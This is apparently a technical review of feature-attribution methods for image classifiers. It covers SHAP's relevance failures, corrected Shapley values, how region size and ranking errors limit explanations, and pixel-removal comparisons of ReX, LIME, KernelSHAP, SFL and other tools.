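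They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs, but this happens for only about 10% of the inputs across all functions. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later extended the argument to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended it to models whose output cannot change abruptly.

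The scores can be defended on the basis of their sign. In the four-feature example, learning that x₁ = 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive score correctly records that x₁ counts in favour of a 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x₁ plays no part in producing or changing the 0. Both points are correct, because Shapley values measure a feature's average effect while other features are unknown, and relevance concerns what guarantees this particular output. But the defence doesn't help users who sort scores by absolute size and read the top feature as the reason for the prediction.

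Another defence of SHAP is that it has proved useful in much published research. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that popularity does not establish rigour and calls for reassessing the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Its examples refute any general guarantee that irrelevant features score zero, but they don't show that any particular published conclusion is wrong.

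By 2024, the critics had stopped blaming Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failures entirely to v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. They replace the average output with 1 if fixing the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if not, then apply the usual Shapley formula. In the two-feature example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same function, which resembles those game theorists use to measure voting power.

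The correction makes the computation harder. For some families of logical circuits, fast algorithms compute ordinary SHAP scores exactly, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for those families. Their later tool, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the overlap between its five top-ranked pixels and SHAP's was at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tabular data, the average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Low overlap doesn't show which tool is right. When nuSHAP works from a sample, it treats a set of pixels as sufficient if no sampled image with the same values in those pixels gets a different label. Few greyscale images match exactly on even a handful of pixels inside the digit, so small sets can pass this test too easily.

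### Does the argument apply to masked images?

In these examples, removing a feature means averaging over all its possible values. If regions are instead masked with a fixed value, each has only two states, visible and masked. Whether the argument still holds then depends on whether the classifier is monotone.

Suppose it is, and suppose we score only whether the label survives. Revealing a region can then restore the label but never remove it, so no region contributes negatively. A region in a minimal sufficient set restores the label when the rest of that set is already visible, so its Shapley value is positive. Revealing a region that is in no minimal sufficient set never changes the score, so its value is 0. Ordinary Shapley values then equal the corrected ones, and an irrelevant region cannot outrank a relevant one.

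Without monotonicity, the problem returns. Take an artificial classifier that keeps "cow" if the head, body and legs are all visible, or if the sky is visible with at most one of them. In the complete photograph, masking the sky changes nothing, while masking any other region loses the label. The head, body and legs together keep the label whether or not the sky is visible, and no other minimal set does so under the stricter meaning of sufficiency. The sky is therefore irrelevant, but most methods rank it first:

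| Score | Head | Body | Legs | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Equally weighted linear coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| RISE | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Contingency responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The argument also applies to masked images, and it affects more than SHAP. Sufficient responsibility, which ReX probably computes, ranks the sky first because the sky alone produces the label when everything else is masked. That ranking is correct under ReX's definition of an explanation, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which part of the complete photograph the label depends on. The older contingency version of responsibility gives the correct ranking for that question in this example.

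The ladybug set resembles the sky in this example because the classifier gives the label when shown only that set, but no longer does when shown a little more of the image. Trained classifiers can therefore behave as the counterexample requires, but these proofs don't show how often that behavior puts the wrong region first.

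## How region size and ranking errors limit an explanation

Region size and ranking accuracy both limit how good an explanation can be. If the regions are too large, the explanation includes every pixel that shares a region with a decisive one, even when the ranking is in the right order. If the ranking is inaccurate, the greedy procedure also includes every useless pixel that ranks above a decisive one. Smaller regions improve granularity, but they usually make the scores noisier and the ranking less accurate.

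### A small patch on a coarse grid

Suppose a classifier keeps its label exactly when a patch of 30 by 30 pixels is completely visible. This patch takes up 1.8% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A method that scores a 4 by 4 grid can only rank whole blocks of 56 by 56 pixels, each of which takes up 6.25% of the image. Even if the method ranks the blocks perfectly, the explanation covers 6.25% of the image when the patch lies inside one block, 12.5% when it crosses the line between two blocks, and 25% when it lies over a point where four blocks meet.

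If the patch is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, these cases have probabilities of 31%, 49% and 20%. The average explanation covers 13% of the image, about seven times the area of the patch. Finer grids do better, but each further step gains less:

| Grid | Scores to estimate | Smallest explanation | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 6.25% | 13.1% | 25% |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 2.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
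| 14 by 14 | 196 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

Restoring single pixels instead of whole blocks hardly helps. All pixels in a block have the same score, so their order is arbitrary. In a random order, nearly all of a block's 3,136 pixels are restored before the last of the patch's 900 pixels.

### One misplaced pixel

Now suppose that every pixel has its own score, so that only the order can be wrong. Write r(p) for the rank of pixel p, with 1 for the highest. For a monotone classifier, the m highest-ranked pixels keep the label exactly when they contain some sufficient set S. They contain S once m reaches the rank of its worst-placed pixel. The greedy procedure stops at the first m that works for any sufficient set, so the number of pixels it returns is

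min over sufficient sets S of ( max over pixels p in S of r(p) )

In words, the explanation is as large as the rank of the worst-placed pixel in the best-placed sufficient set.

If the only minimal sufficient set has 500 pixels and they fill the top 500 ranks, the explanation has 500 pixels, or 1% of the image. If 499 of them fill the top ranks but the last is ranked 5,000th, the explanation has 5,000 pixels, or 10% of the image, so one ranking error makes it ten times too large. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.999999, so an ordinary measure of rank agreement would not reveal the error.

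Such errors are also more likely when a set is large. If each pixel in a set of 500 independently has a 0.1% chance of being badly misplaced, there is a 39% chance that at least one is.

Ranking errors usually matter less in real networks than in this example. If any 450 of the 500 pixels are enough for the label, the formula uses the sufficient set that the ranking places best, so 50 pixels can be misplaced without harm. For classifiers that are not monotone, the formula gives only a lower limit. The returned set must contain a minimal sufficient set, but extra pixels may have removed the label earlier and delayed the stop.

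The formula also applies to blocks, where each ranking error adds more area to the explanation. If the patch lies over four blocks of the 4 by 4 grid and one of them ranks tenth, the explanation covers ten blocks, or 62.5% of the image.

### The units that each method scores

The smallest unit with a score of its own varies enormously between methods. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual settings give roughly these sizes:

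| Method | Smallest unit | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | One of about 60 segments, 840 pixels on average | 1.7% |
| RISE | A cell of a 7 by 7 grid, smoothed and shifted | 2.0% |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | A cell of 32 by 32 pixels | 2.0% |
| Grad-CAM on VGG | A cell of 16 by 16 pixels | 0.5% |
| SFL (DeepCover) | One pixel | 0.002% |
| Causal responsibility, 2021 | A rectangle of about 22 by 22 pixels | 1% |
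| Causal responsibility, 2026 | A rectangle of fewer than 10 pixels | 0.02% |

The 2021 version of causal responsibility ends with larger regions because Chockler and colleagues stopped dividing a rectangle once its height or width fell below a tenth of the image's.

Coarse cells limit an explanation most when labels differ in small details. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, study classifiers for bird species and dog breeds. They point out that the usual maps highlight the whole bird whether the classifier correctly answers "Laysan albatross" or wrongly answers "frigatebird", so the map doesn't help explain the mistake. Their method scores each cell of the last convolutional layer by weakening the layer's values around it and measuring how far the prediction falls. It then replaces the highest-scoring cell of the misclassified image with a similar cell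 from correctly classified images, and repeats this until the classifier gives the correct label. The replaced cells show which parts of the bird led to the error.

This separates neighbouring cells better than Grad-CAM does, but on ResNet50 each cell still corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, which can include a small bird's whole head. The method also needs access to the network's layers.

### Why smaller regions need more queries

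Methods that use random mutants typically compare the classifier's mean output when a region is visible and when it is masked. With n mutants, each showing about half of the regions, the standard error of the difference between these means is about 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. The number of regions affects the size of the difference being estimated but not its standard error.

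Suppose the parts of the patch contribute additively to the output, each in proportion to its area. If m regions share the patch, each has about 1/m of its effect, and detecting one region's effect as reliably as the whole patch's takes m² times as many mutants. The patch touches two blocks on average on the 4 by 4 grid and 21 cells on the 28 by 28 grid, so the finer grid needs about a hundred times as many mutants.

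The problem is far worse if the classifier needs the whole patch. If each mutant shows a random half of the cells, only about one in two million contains all 21 cells of the patch, so almost certainly none of the 8,000 mutants that RISE used per image would keep the label. DeepCover masks single pixels at random, so its mutants would practically never contain every pixel of such a patch. It can work only because real networks still recognise many objects when a large share of their pixels is missing.

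Dividing an image into smaller regions also creates more irrelevant regions that can score highly by chance, as with DeepCover's single pixels. The highest score averages about 1.8 standard errors above zero among 16 regions with no effect, and about 4.2 among 50,000 pixels with no effect.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues measured this loss of stability in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents, and used LIME to explain its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. To measure stability, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same document with different random mutants and calculated the Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings. They compared two standard segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text.

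| Segmentation | Correlation between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |

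Among the segmentations that combine text boxes with a grid of at least 4 by 4, a finer grid always made the rankings less repeatable. More mutants raised the correlation, but segmentations with many regions needed far more mutants before it stabilized. Repeatable rankings aren't necessarily correct, though. The plain 4 by 4 grid gave the most repeatable rankings, partly because it has only 16 scores to estimate, but its deletion score was worse than that of either standard algorithm.

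### Sharper maps from coarse regions

A method can get fine detail from large regions by averaging over many random placements of them. Suppose it places a grid of 56-by-56-pixel blocks at random over the image, finds the blocks that contain part of the decisive patch, and divides a score of 1 equally among them. Every pixel in the patch always lies in a scoring block, while a pixel outside the patch scores zero whenever a grid line falls between it and the patch. After enough placements, only the patch's 900 pixels have the highest average score, even though each block covers 3,136 pixels.

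If we ignore the edges of the image, the pixels that share the top score cover 14% of the image on average after one placement, 4.5% after five, 2.4% after 20 and 1.8% after 100. The last figure is almost exactly the size of the patch.

Averaging over random partitions is why ReX's map of the partly hidden bus became sharper with more random starts. In the 2021 version, Chockler and colleagues cut the rectangles of a similar photograph only twice, so most of the detail in the final map had to come from the 50 random partitions. The result is less exact than in the idealised example because the rectangles differ in size and the procedure follows only some of them. RISE gets a similar benefit from shifting its grid at random. Averaging cannot help if the coarse scores consistently misrank the regions.

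### Better segments for LIME

LIME doesn't average over different segmentations, so each explanation depends on one division of the image. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that LIME selected very different parts of the image depending on the algorithm. Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas that people had marked. This low agreement is evidence about plausibility, but the variation between algorithms is also a problem for faithfulness, because the classifier was the same each time.

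Many document scans in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code specific to one class, and other researchers had already shown that classifiers lose much of their accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents and found 15 in which LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC segments, the code was among the top five regions in only five of these 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so a user would probably have missed the shortcut.

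Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the size of the segments, which merge the code with the background around it. Merging alone should not have this effect, because masking a segment that contains the whole code still removes the code. A more likely cause is that SLIC sometimes splits the code across segments. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the shape detector shows how quickly LIME's coefficients shrink when the evidence is spread over several regions. The comparison also favours the text boxes, because they were used to select the 15 documents.

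The text boxes' excellent insertion and deletion scores also need some caution, because their advantage depends heavily on how the test treats the background. When Telnoff and colleagues added the remaining background as one more region, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and the deletion score rose from 0.031 to 0.359.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's segmentation with SAM (Segment Anything), a network trained to outline objects. They compared SAM with SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb and Watershed, adjusting the settings so that all five methods produced about 21 segments per image. This separates the effect of the segments' shape from that of their number. They explained EfficientNetB4's decisions on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 256 mutants for each and highlighting at most three segments.

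| Result with standard LIME | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that keep the label when only the highlighted segments are visible | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Photographs that lose the label when the highlighted segments are masked | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |

LIME was much better at finding necessary pixels with SAM's segments, but hardly better at finding sufficient ones. This could be because the other algorithms cut an object into several pieces. One or two pieces may be enough for the label, but when LIME highlights those and they are masked, the remaining pieces can preserve the label. SAM's highlighted segments also appear to have been larger, at about 17% of the image compared with 12% to 15% for the other algorithms, which would explain part of the gain.

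Replacing LIME's standard scoring procedure with any of three published variants changed these two results by at most four photographs, far less than changing the segmentation did. The variants had a larger effect on the area under the confidence curve as segments are removed until the label changes, where lower is better. Standard LIME scored worse with SAM (1.12) than with SLIC (0.81), but the three variants scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with SAM.

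The advantage was smaller on other networks. For ResNet-101, masking the highlighted segments removed the label from 56 photographs with SAM and 40 with SLIC. For ConvNext, the counts were 67 and 64. Knab and colleagues also warn that SAM may do worse than traditional algorithms where recognising the relevant features takes specialist knowledge. Their procedure merges segments of fewer than 500 pixels into a neighbouring segment, so a very small piece of evidence cannot get its own score.

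### Which settings matter most

Published methods differ in many settings at once, so comparing them doesn't reveal which setting is responsible for differences in their results. Pihlgren and Främling therefore took the methods apart and recombined their components into more than 300 procedures. They tested these on one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which took close to a billion runs of the networks. They measured quality with a variant of the insertion score minus the deletion score, using ten equal steps.

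With thousands of random mutants, the choice between LIME's, RISE's and KernelSHAP's formulas hardly mattered, but the way the mutants were chosen mattered much more. KernelSHAP's usual sampling is more likely to produce mutants with very few or very many regions masked. RISE's formula scored 17.8% with this sampling and 25.6% when each region was masked with a probability of one half. KernelSHAP's own formula also scored higher with one-half masking, at 24.0% compared with 18.8%.

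Using more mutants helped, with diminishing returns. With RISE's formula and random masking, 400 mutants were enough for a score of 22.9%. Masking one region at a time took at most 50 runs and scored 13.3%.

To test the shape of the regions, Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC segments. They also compared giving every pixel in a region the same score with calculating a separate score for each pixel. Their masks fade towards the edges of a region, so they could score a pixel by averaging the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask affected it. These figures average over all their sampling methods:

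| Regions and scoring | LIME's formula | KernelSHAP's formula | RISE's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 18.2% | 18.3% | 18.8% |

Both changes helped with every formula. Scoring pixels separately helped more on the grid than on SLIC segments, probably because SLIC's borders already follow edges in the photograph. But it adds little information about individual pixels, since no mutant masks a pixel independently of its neighbours. It relies mostly on the assumption that importance changes smoothly across the image, and the gain suggests that this assumption is often reasonable.

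The study held the number of regions at about 49, so it shows that region shape matters but not which size is best. It also used three older networks and a single measure based on removing pixels.

### When important pixels lie in unimportant regions

Refining only the promising regions takes less computation than using a fine grid, but a method may drop a region too early. There is little evidence for ReX's assumption that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. In 2021, Chockler and colleagues called it "heuristically true in our experiments" and attributed this to the continuous nature of images. In 2026, Chockler and colleagues pointed to the strong correlations between pixels. Neither paper reports how often the assumption holds.

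On a small image divided into 16 regions, a computer could run the classifier on all 65,536 mutants, calculate each region's exact responsibility, and check whether the most responsible regions lie in the quarters that ReX would keep.

The assumption fails in some simple cases. Suppose a monotone classifier keeps the label "cat" if the visible pixels include both ears or a patch of fur. The ears are patches of 10 by 10 pixels in the upper left and upper right quarters of the image, and the fur is a patch of 30 by 30 pixels in the lower right quarter. The two ears form a sufficient set of 200 pixels, so each ear pixel has a sufficient responsibility of 1/200, while each fur pixel has 1/900. The order reverses for whole quarters. The lower right quarter keeps the label alone and has a responsibility of 1, while each upper quarter needs the other and has 1/2. By default, ReX refines only the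 smallest combination of quarters that keeps the label, so it refines the lower right quarter and discards the ears. The explanation then has at least 900 pixels, although 200 would be enough.

More random starts help only if some of them put both ears in the same rectangle. If the ears are near opposite sides of the image, almost every cut separates them.

Chockler and colleagues concede the case of an important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones. This case is harmless if the classifier is monotone and the pixel is sufficient by itself, because every rectangle that contains the pixel keeps the label. It becomes a problem when the surrounding pixels remove the label, as they did when the ladybug was classified as an "eft" once more of the photograph was visible. ReX could then drop a rectangle even though a small patch inside it is sufficient.

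### Images with a billion pixels

Region size matters most when images are very large. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, study images in which the evidence can fill less than 0.01% of the area. In an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, 0.01% is a patch of about 82 by 82 pixels. One cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers more than 200 times the area of that patch.

Their method, WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine), starts with a 4 by 4 grid. It replaces one square at a time with a coarse version of its own content and measures how much the classifier's score for the label changes. If a square's effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, WaFR splits the square into four and repeats the process, down to squares of about 8 pixels. Finally, it uses 127 random masks and a regression to rank the rest of the image.

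The search needs one run for the original image, 16 for the first grid and four for every square it cuts. If it cuts at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, the number of runs is at most

17 + 4kℓ

The search takes eight levels to get from an image 8,192 pixels on a side to squares 8 pixels on a side. If it cuts one square at each level, it takes 49 runs, or 176 including the random masks. Testing every 8-by-8-pixel square separately would take more than a million runs.

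Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial scenes in which a small network had to detect a checkerboard with sides of 16 to 256 pixels. On average, WaFR needed only 4.7 more runs each time the image side doubled. At an image side of 8,192 pixels, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel lay inside the checkerboard in every scene. With about the same number of runs, RISE found the checkerboard in 98% of the scenes at 512 pixels but in 25% at 8,192, where its grid cells were far larger than the checkerboard.

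They also varied the size of the smallest square. Squares of 16 or 32 pixels located the evidence less precisely than squares of 8 pixels. Squares of 4 pixels located it more precisely but needed about 25% more runs. This suggests that smaller squares are worth the extra runs when the method uses them only where it has found an effect. The search was less useful on images of ordinary size. On 100 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, it gave worse insertion and deletion scores than the regression alone, although it used 306 runs instead of 1,024.

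WaFR assumes, much as ReX does, that a square can be dropped if masking it has little effect. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for redundant evidence. If an image contains two checkerboards and either is enough for the classifier, the search may refine neither. ReX handles this case better because it also tests each region with the others masked. WaFR does handle cases where the classifier needs all the evidence together. With a simulated classifier whose output was the lowest score among 16 separate targets, WaFR found 98.8% of the targets, because masking any one of them lowered the output.

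The largest images in the study were microscope slides of lymph nodes, with between 1 and 5.5 billion pixels each. WaFR took a median of 176 runs per slide. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.949 for ranking tumour patches above nearby tissue, compared with 0.922 for h-Shap, another method that cuts squares into four. On one slide, Danese and colleagues counted 27,968 runs for h-Shap and 458 for WaFR. Grad-CAM, which is not query-only, located the tumours better than WaFR. The smallest unit on these slides was a patch of 224 by 224 pixels, as large as the whole photograph in the earlier examples.

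Very small evidence also makes a ranking harder to measure. If the evidence fills 0.01% of an image and a deletion test removes 1% of the pixels at each step, the first step can remove all the evidence. The test then cannot distinguish a ranking that puts the evidence first from one that puts it anywhere else in the top 1%. Danese and colleagues therefore used steps that start very small and grow.

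## What pixel-removal tests show about LIME, SHAP, SFL and responsibility

Explanation size, insertion and deletion all test a ranking by running the classifier as pixels are added or removed in ranked order. Two comparisons apply such tests to several of these methods. SFL produced the smallest explanations in the 2020 comparison, ahead of LIME, SHAP and three other tools, and causal responsibility produced the smallest in the 2026 one. Neither comparison includes both SFL and ReX, and the developers of the winning tool ran the tests each time. ReX's documentation lists the 2020 paper on DeepCover as the first paper on ReX. In the 2026 comparison, the general-purpose version of SHAP did no better than a random order, probably because of its software settings.

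### SFL against five other tools in 2020

Sun and colleagues compared DeepCover with LIME, SHAP, RISE, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using the network VGG16. Extremal Perturbations searches for the region of a fixed size that most supports the label. It uses the network's gradient to adjust a smooth mask, so it is not query-only.

The first test restored pixels in the order each method ranked them until the classifier gave the original label again. DeepCover needed at most 10% of the pixels for nearly 40% of the photographs. Extremal Perturbations came second, needing that few for about half as many photographs.

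The second test masked the highest-ranked pixels until the label changed. With DeepCover's ranking, masking at most 2% of the pixels, or about 1,000, changed the label in 60% of the photographs. Extremal Perturbations needed 4% to reach the same share. DeepCover therefore did best both at finding pixels that restore the label and at finding pixels whose masking changes it.

Two details of the set-up weaken the comparison. Sun and colleagues chose DeepCover's settings by experiment but took the other tools from public software packages. They also give only a version number for SHAP, 0.29.1, although the SHAP package contains several methods that can score images differently.

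### ReX against other tools in 2026

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX with the classifiers ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large (a newer convolutional network) and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and learns how they relate to each other. They used photographs from ImageNet, VOC, ECSSD and "Photobombing", a set they made by pasting black patches onto ImageNet photographs without changing the label. VOC and ECSSD include outlines of the objects.

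They ran every tool with its default settings and applied ReX's extraction step to every ranking. RISE came from its own authors' code, and the other rival tools came from Captum. These are the mean explanation sizes, as percentages of the image:

| Classifier and photographs | ReX | LIME | KernelSHAP | GradientShap | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3.3 | 6.5 | 66.9 | 28.6 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
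| ResNet50, VOC | 4.3 | 11.2 | 77.4 | 38.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 4.2 | 10.1 | 72.6 | 35.3 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| ResNet50, Photobombing | 3.0 | 5.1 | 66.0 | 29.6 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16.9 | 22.5 | 54.8 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 62.8 |
| ViT, VOC | 22.1 | 27.7 | 66.9 | 50.2 | 40.5 | 71.5 |
| ViT, ECSSD | 20.1 | 27.0 | 61.9 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 |
| ViT, Photobombing | 14.0 | 17.5 | 51.7 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 60.3 |
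| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 2.9 | 4.9 | 43.6 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt, VOC | 3.6 | 6.9 | 57.4 | 22.7 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt, ECSSD | 3.6 | 8.5 | 56.2 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| ConvNeXt, Photobombing | 3.0 | 5.1 | 38.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

ReX produces the smallest explanations in all twelve rows. Grad-CAM comes second on both convolutional networks, and LIME comes second on the transformer. ReX's lead is sometimes small, as on ConvNeXt with ImageNet, where its explanations are only about 250 pixels smaller than Grad-CAM's.

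The difference in means is also larger than the difference on a typical photograph. For ResNet50 and ImageNet, LIME's sizes have a mean of 6.5% and a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points. Since no size can be below zero, a few photographs must have very large explanations that pull up the mean. This would happen if LIME occasionally ranked a decisive segment far too low. ReX's standard deviation is 3.5 points. ReX also has the lowest median on every classifier, so its lead doesn't come only from avoiding such failures.

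### LIME and GradientShap win on other scores

Each cell in the next table gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. Chockler and colleagues divided both scores by the classifier's confidence in the original image.

| Classifier and photographs | ReX | LIME | KernelSHAP | GradientShap | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 1.11 / 0.34 | 0.99 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.37 | 1.01 / 0.41 |
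| ResNet50, VOC | 1.22 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.23 | 1.05 / 0.28 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 1.22 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.28 | 1.02 / 0.29 |
| ResNet50, Photobombing | 1.05 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.89 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.36 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.25 |
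| ViT, VOC | 0.70 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.48 / 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.19 |
| ViT, ECSSD | 0.73 / 0.15 | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.23 |
| ViT, Photobombing | 0.69 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.88 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.44 |
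| ConvNeXt, VOC | 0.88 / 0.21 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.64 / 0.10 | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt, ECSSD | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.72 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.27 |
| ConvNeXt, Photobombing | 0.85 / 0.32 | 0.86 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.37 |

ReX has the highest insertion score in seven rows and LIME in the other five, including all four for the transformer. LIME also has lower, and therefore better, deletion scores than ReX on the transformer, even though its explanations are larger. A method with larger explanations can still have a higher insertion score because that score also depends on the confidence before and after the label returns. LIME fits its scores to the classifier's confidence, whereas ReX records only whether the label survives, which may be why LIME's ranking raises the confidence more steadily.

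GradientShap has the lowest deletion score of the six tools in every row, although its explanations are among the largest. This is probably because it scores every colour value separately, which scatters its highest-ranked pixels. Masking scattered pixels damages every part of an object, but no part is intact when only those pixels are shown. Grad-CAM has the opposite pattern on ResNet50, where its smooth maps rank second on explanation size and last on deletion. Chockler and colleagues dispute that a low deletion score is desirable.

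### Why KernelSHAP looks like a random order

KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores differ by at most 0.01 in all twelve rows. A random pixel order would produce the same pattern. Inserting k random pixels and deleting all but k random pixels both leave a random set of k pixels visible. Both curves therefore average the classifier's confidence over the same kind of images, in opposite order, and their areas should be equal if the masking value is the same. A ranking with useful information should give a higher insertion score than deletion score. LIME's difference is at least 0.34 in every row.

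KernelSHAP's default settings in Captum are a more likely explanation for its results than Chockler and colleagues' suggestion that it may not be a natural fit for images. Unless the user groups the pixels, Captum treats each of an image's 150,528 colour values as a separate feature. The text of Captum's *KernelShap* page gives the default number of mutants as 50, but the source code sets it to 25. The first two of those 25 are always the complete image and the fully masked one, which leaves 23 random mutants to distinguish 150,528 features.

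The random mutants are also a poor choice for so many features. Captum draws the number k of visible features with a probability proportional to

1 / [k × (M − k)]

where M is the total number of features. With M = 150,528, about 15 of the 23 random mutants show either less than 1% or more than 99% of the colour values. The classifier should treat most of these almost like the blank image or the complete one. Only about four mutants show between 10% and 90% of the values.

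Captum then fits an ordinary linear regression with far more unknowns than data points, so infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. The standard software picks the one with the smallest coefficients overall. A feature's score then depends only on which mutants showed it, so a colour value on the ladybug and one on the leaf beside it get identical scores if they were visible in the same mutants. The classifier's outputs determine how much each mutant counts, but 23 outputs are too few to separate the insect from the leaf.

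LIME probably didn't run with one feature per colour value. Captum builds KernelSHAP on its LIME code and uses the same function to form features for both, so LIME would have had much the same problem without superpixels. Chockler and colleagues describe LIME as relying on a segmentation of the image, and an explanation size of 6.5% would be hard to achieve without one. If LIME had superpixels and KernelSHAP did not, the differences between their results in the tables reflect the choice of features more than the formulas.

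This diagnosis is based on Captum's defaults and Chockler and colleagues' statement that they used default settings, and it would need to be checked against their evaluation code. Pihlgren and Främling's experiment supports it, because KernelSHAP's formula came within two percentage points of LIME's when both used the same regions and thousands of the same mutants. Defaults also differ between packages. *KernelShap* in PnPXAI, another explanation toolkit, also uses 25 mutants by default but groups the pixels with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm.

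KernelSHAP's near-random pixel order is a useful control for the other scores. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, KernelSHAP has a better deletion score (0.26) than ReX, LIME, RISE or Grad-CAM. So a ranking with almost no information can beat informative ones on this score just by scattering the masked pixels over the whole image.

DeepCover scores single pixels from noisy counts, so its highest-ranked pixels are probably scattered too. This may have helped it succeed against the smooth regions of Extremal Perturbations in the 2020 masking test, but scatter alone is unlikely to explain the result. With the near-random order, ResNet50 gives the original label again once about two thirds of the pixels are visible, so masking a random 2% should rarely change that label. VGG16 may be more sensitive to masking, but probably not by that much. Including a random ranking in the 2020 test would have shown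 how much of DeepCover's lead came from scatter.

### How the test favours ReX

ReX searches for small regions that keep the label when everything else is masked. Explanation size measures the same property, using ReX's own extraction step. The other methods were designed for different purposes. LIME approximates the classifier's confidence on mutants that resemble the original image, and Grad-CAM doesn't mask anything. Their rankings could reflect the classifier equally well in some other respect and still produce larger explanations.

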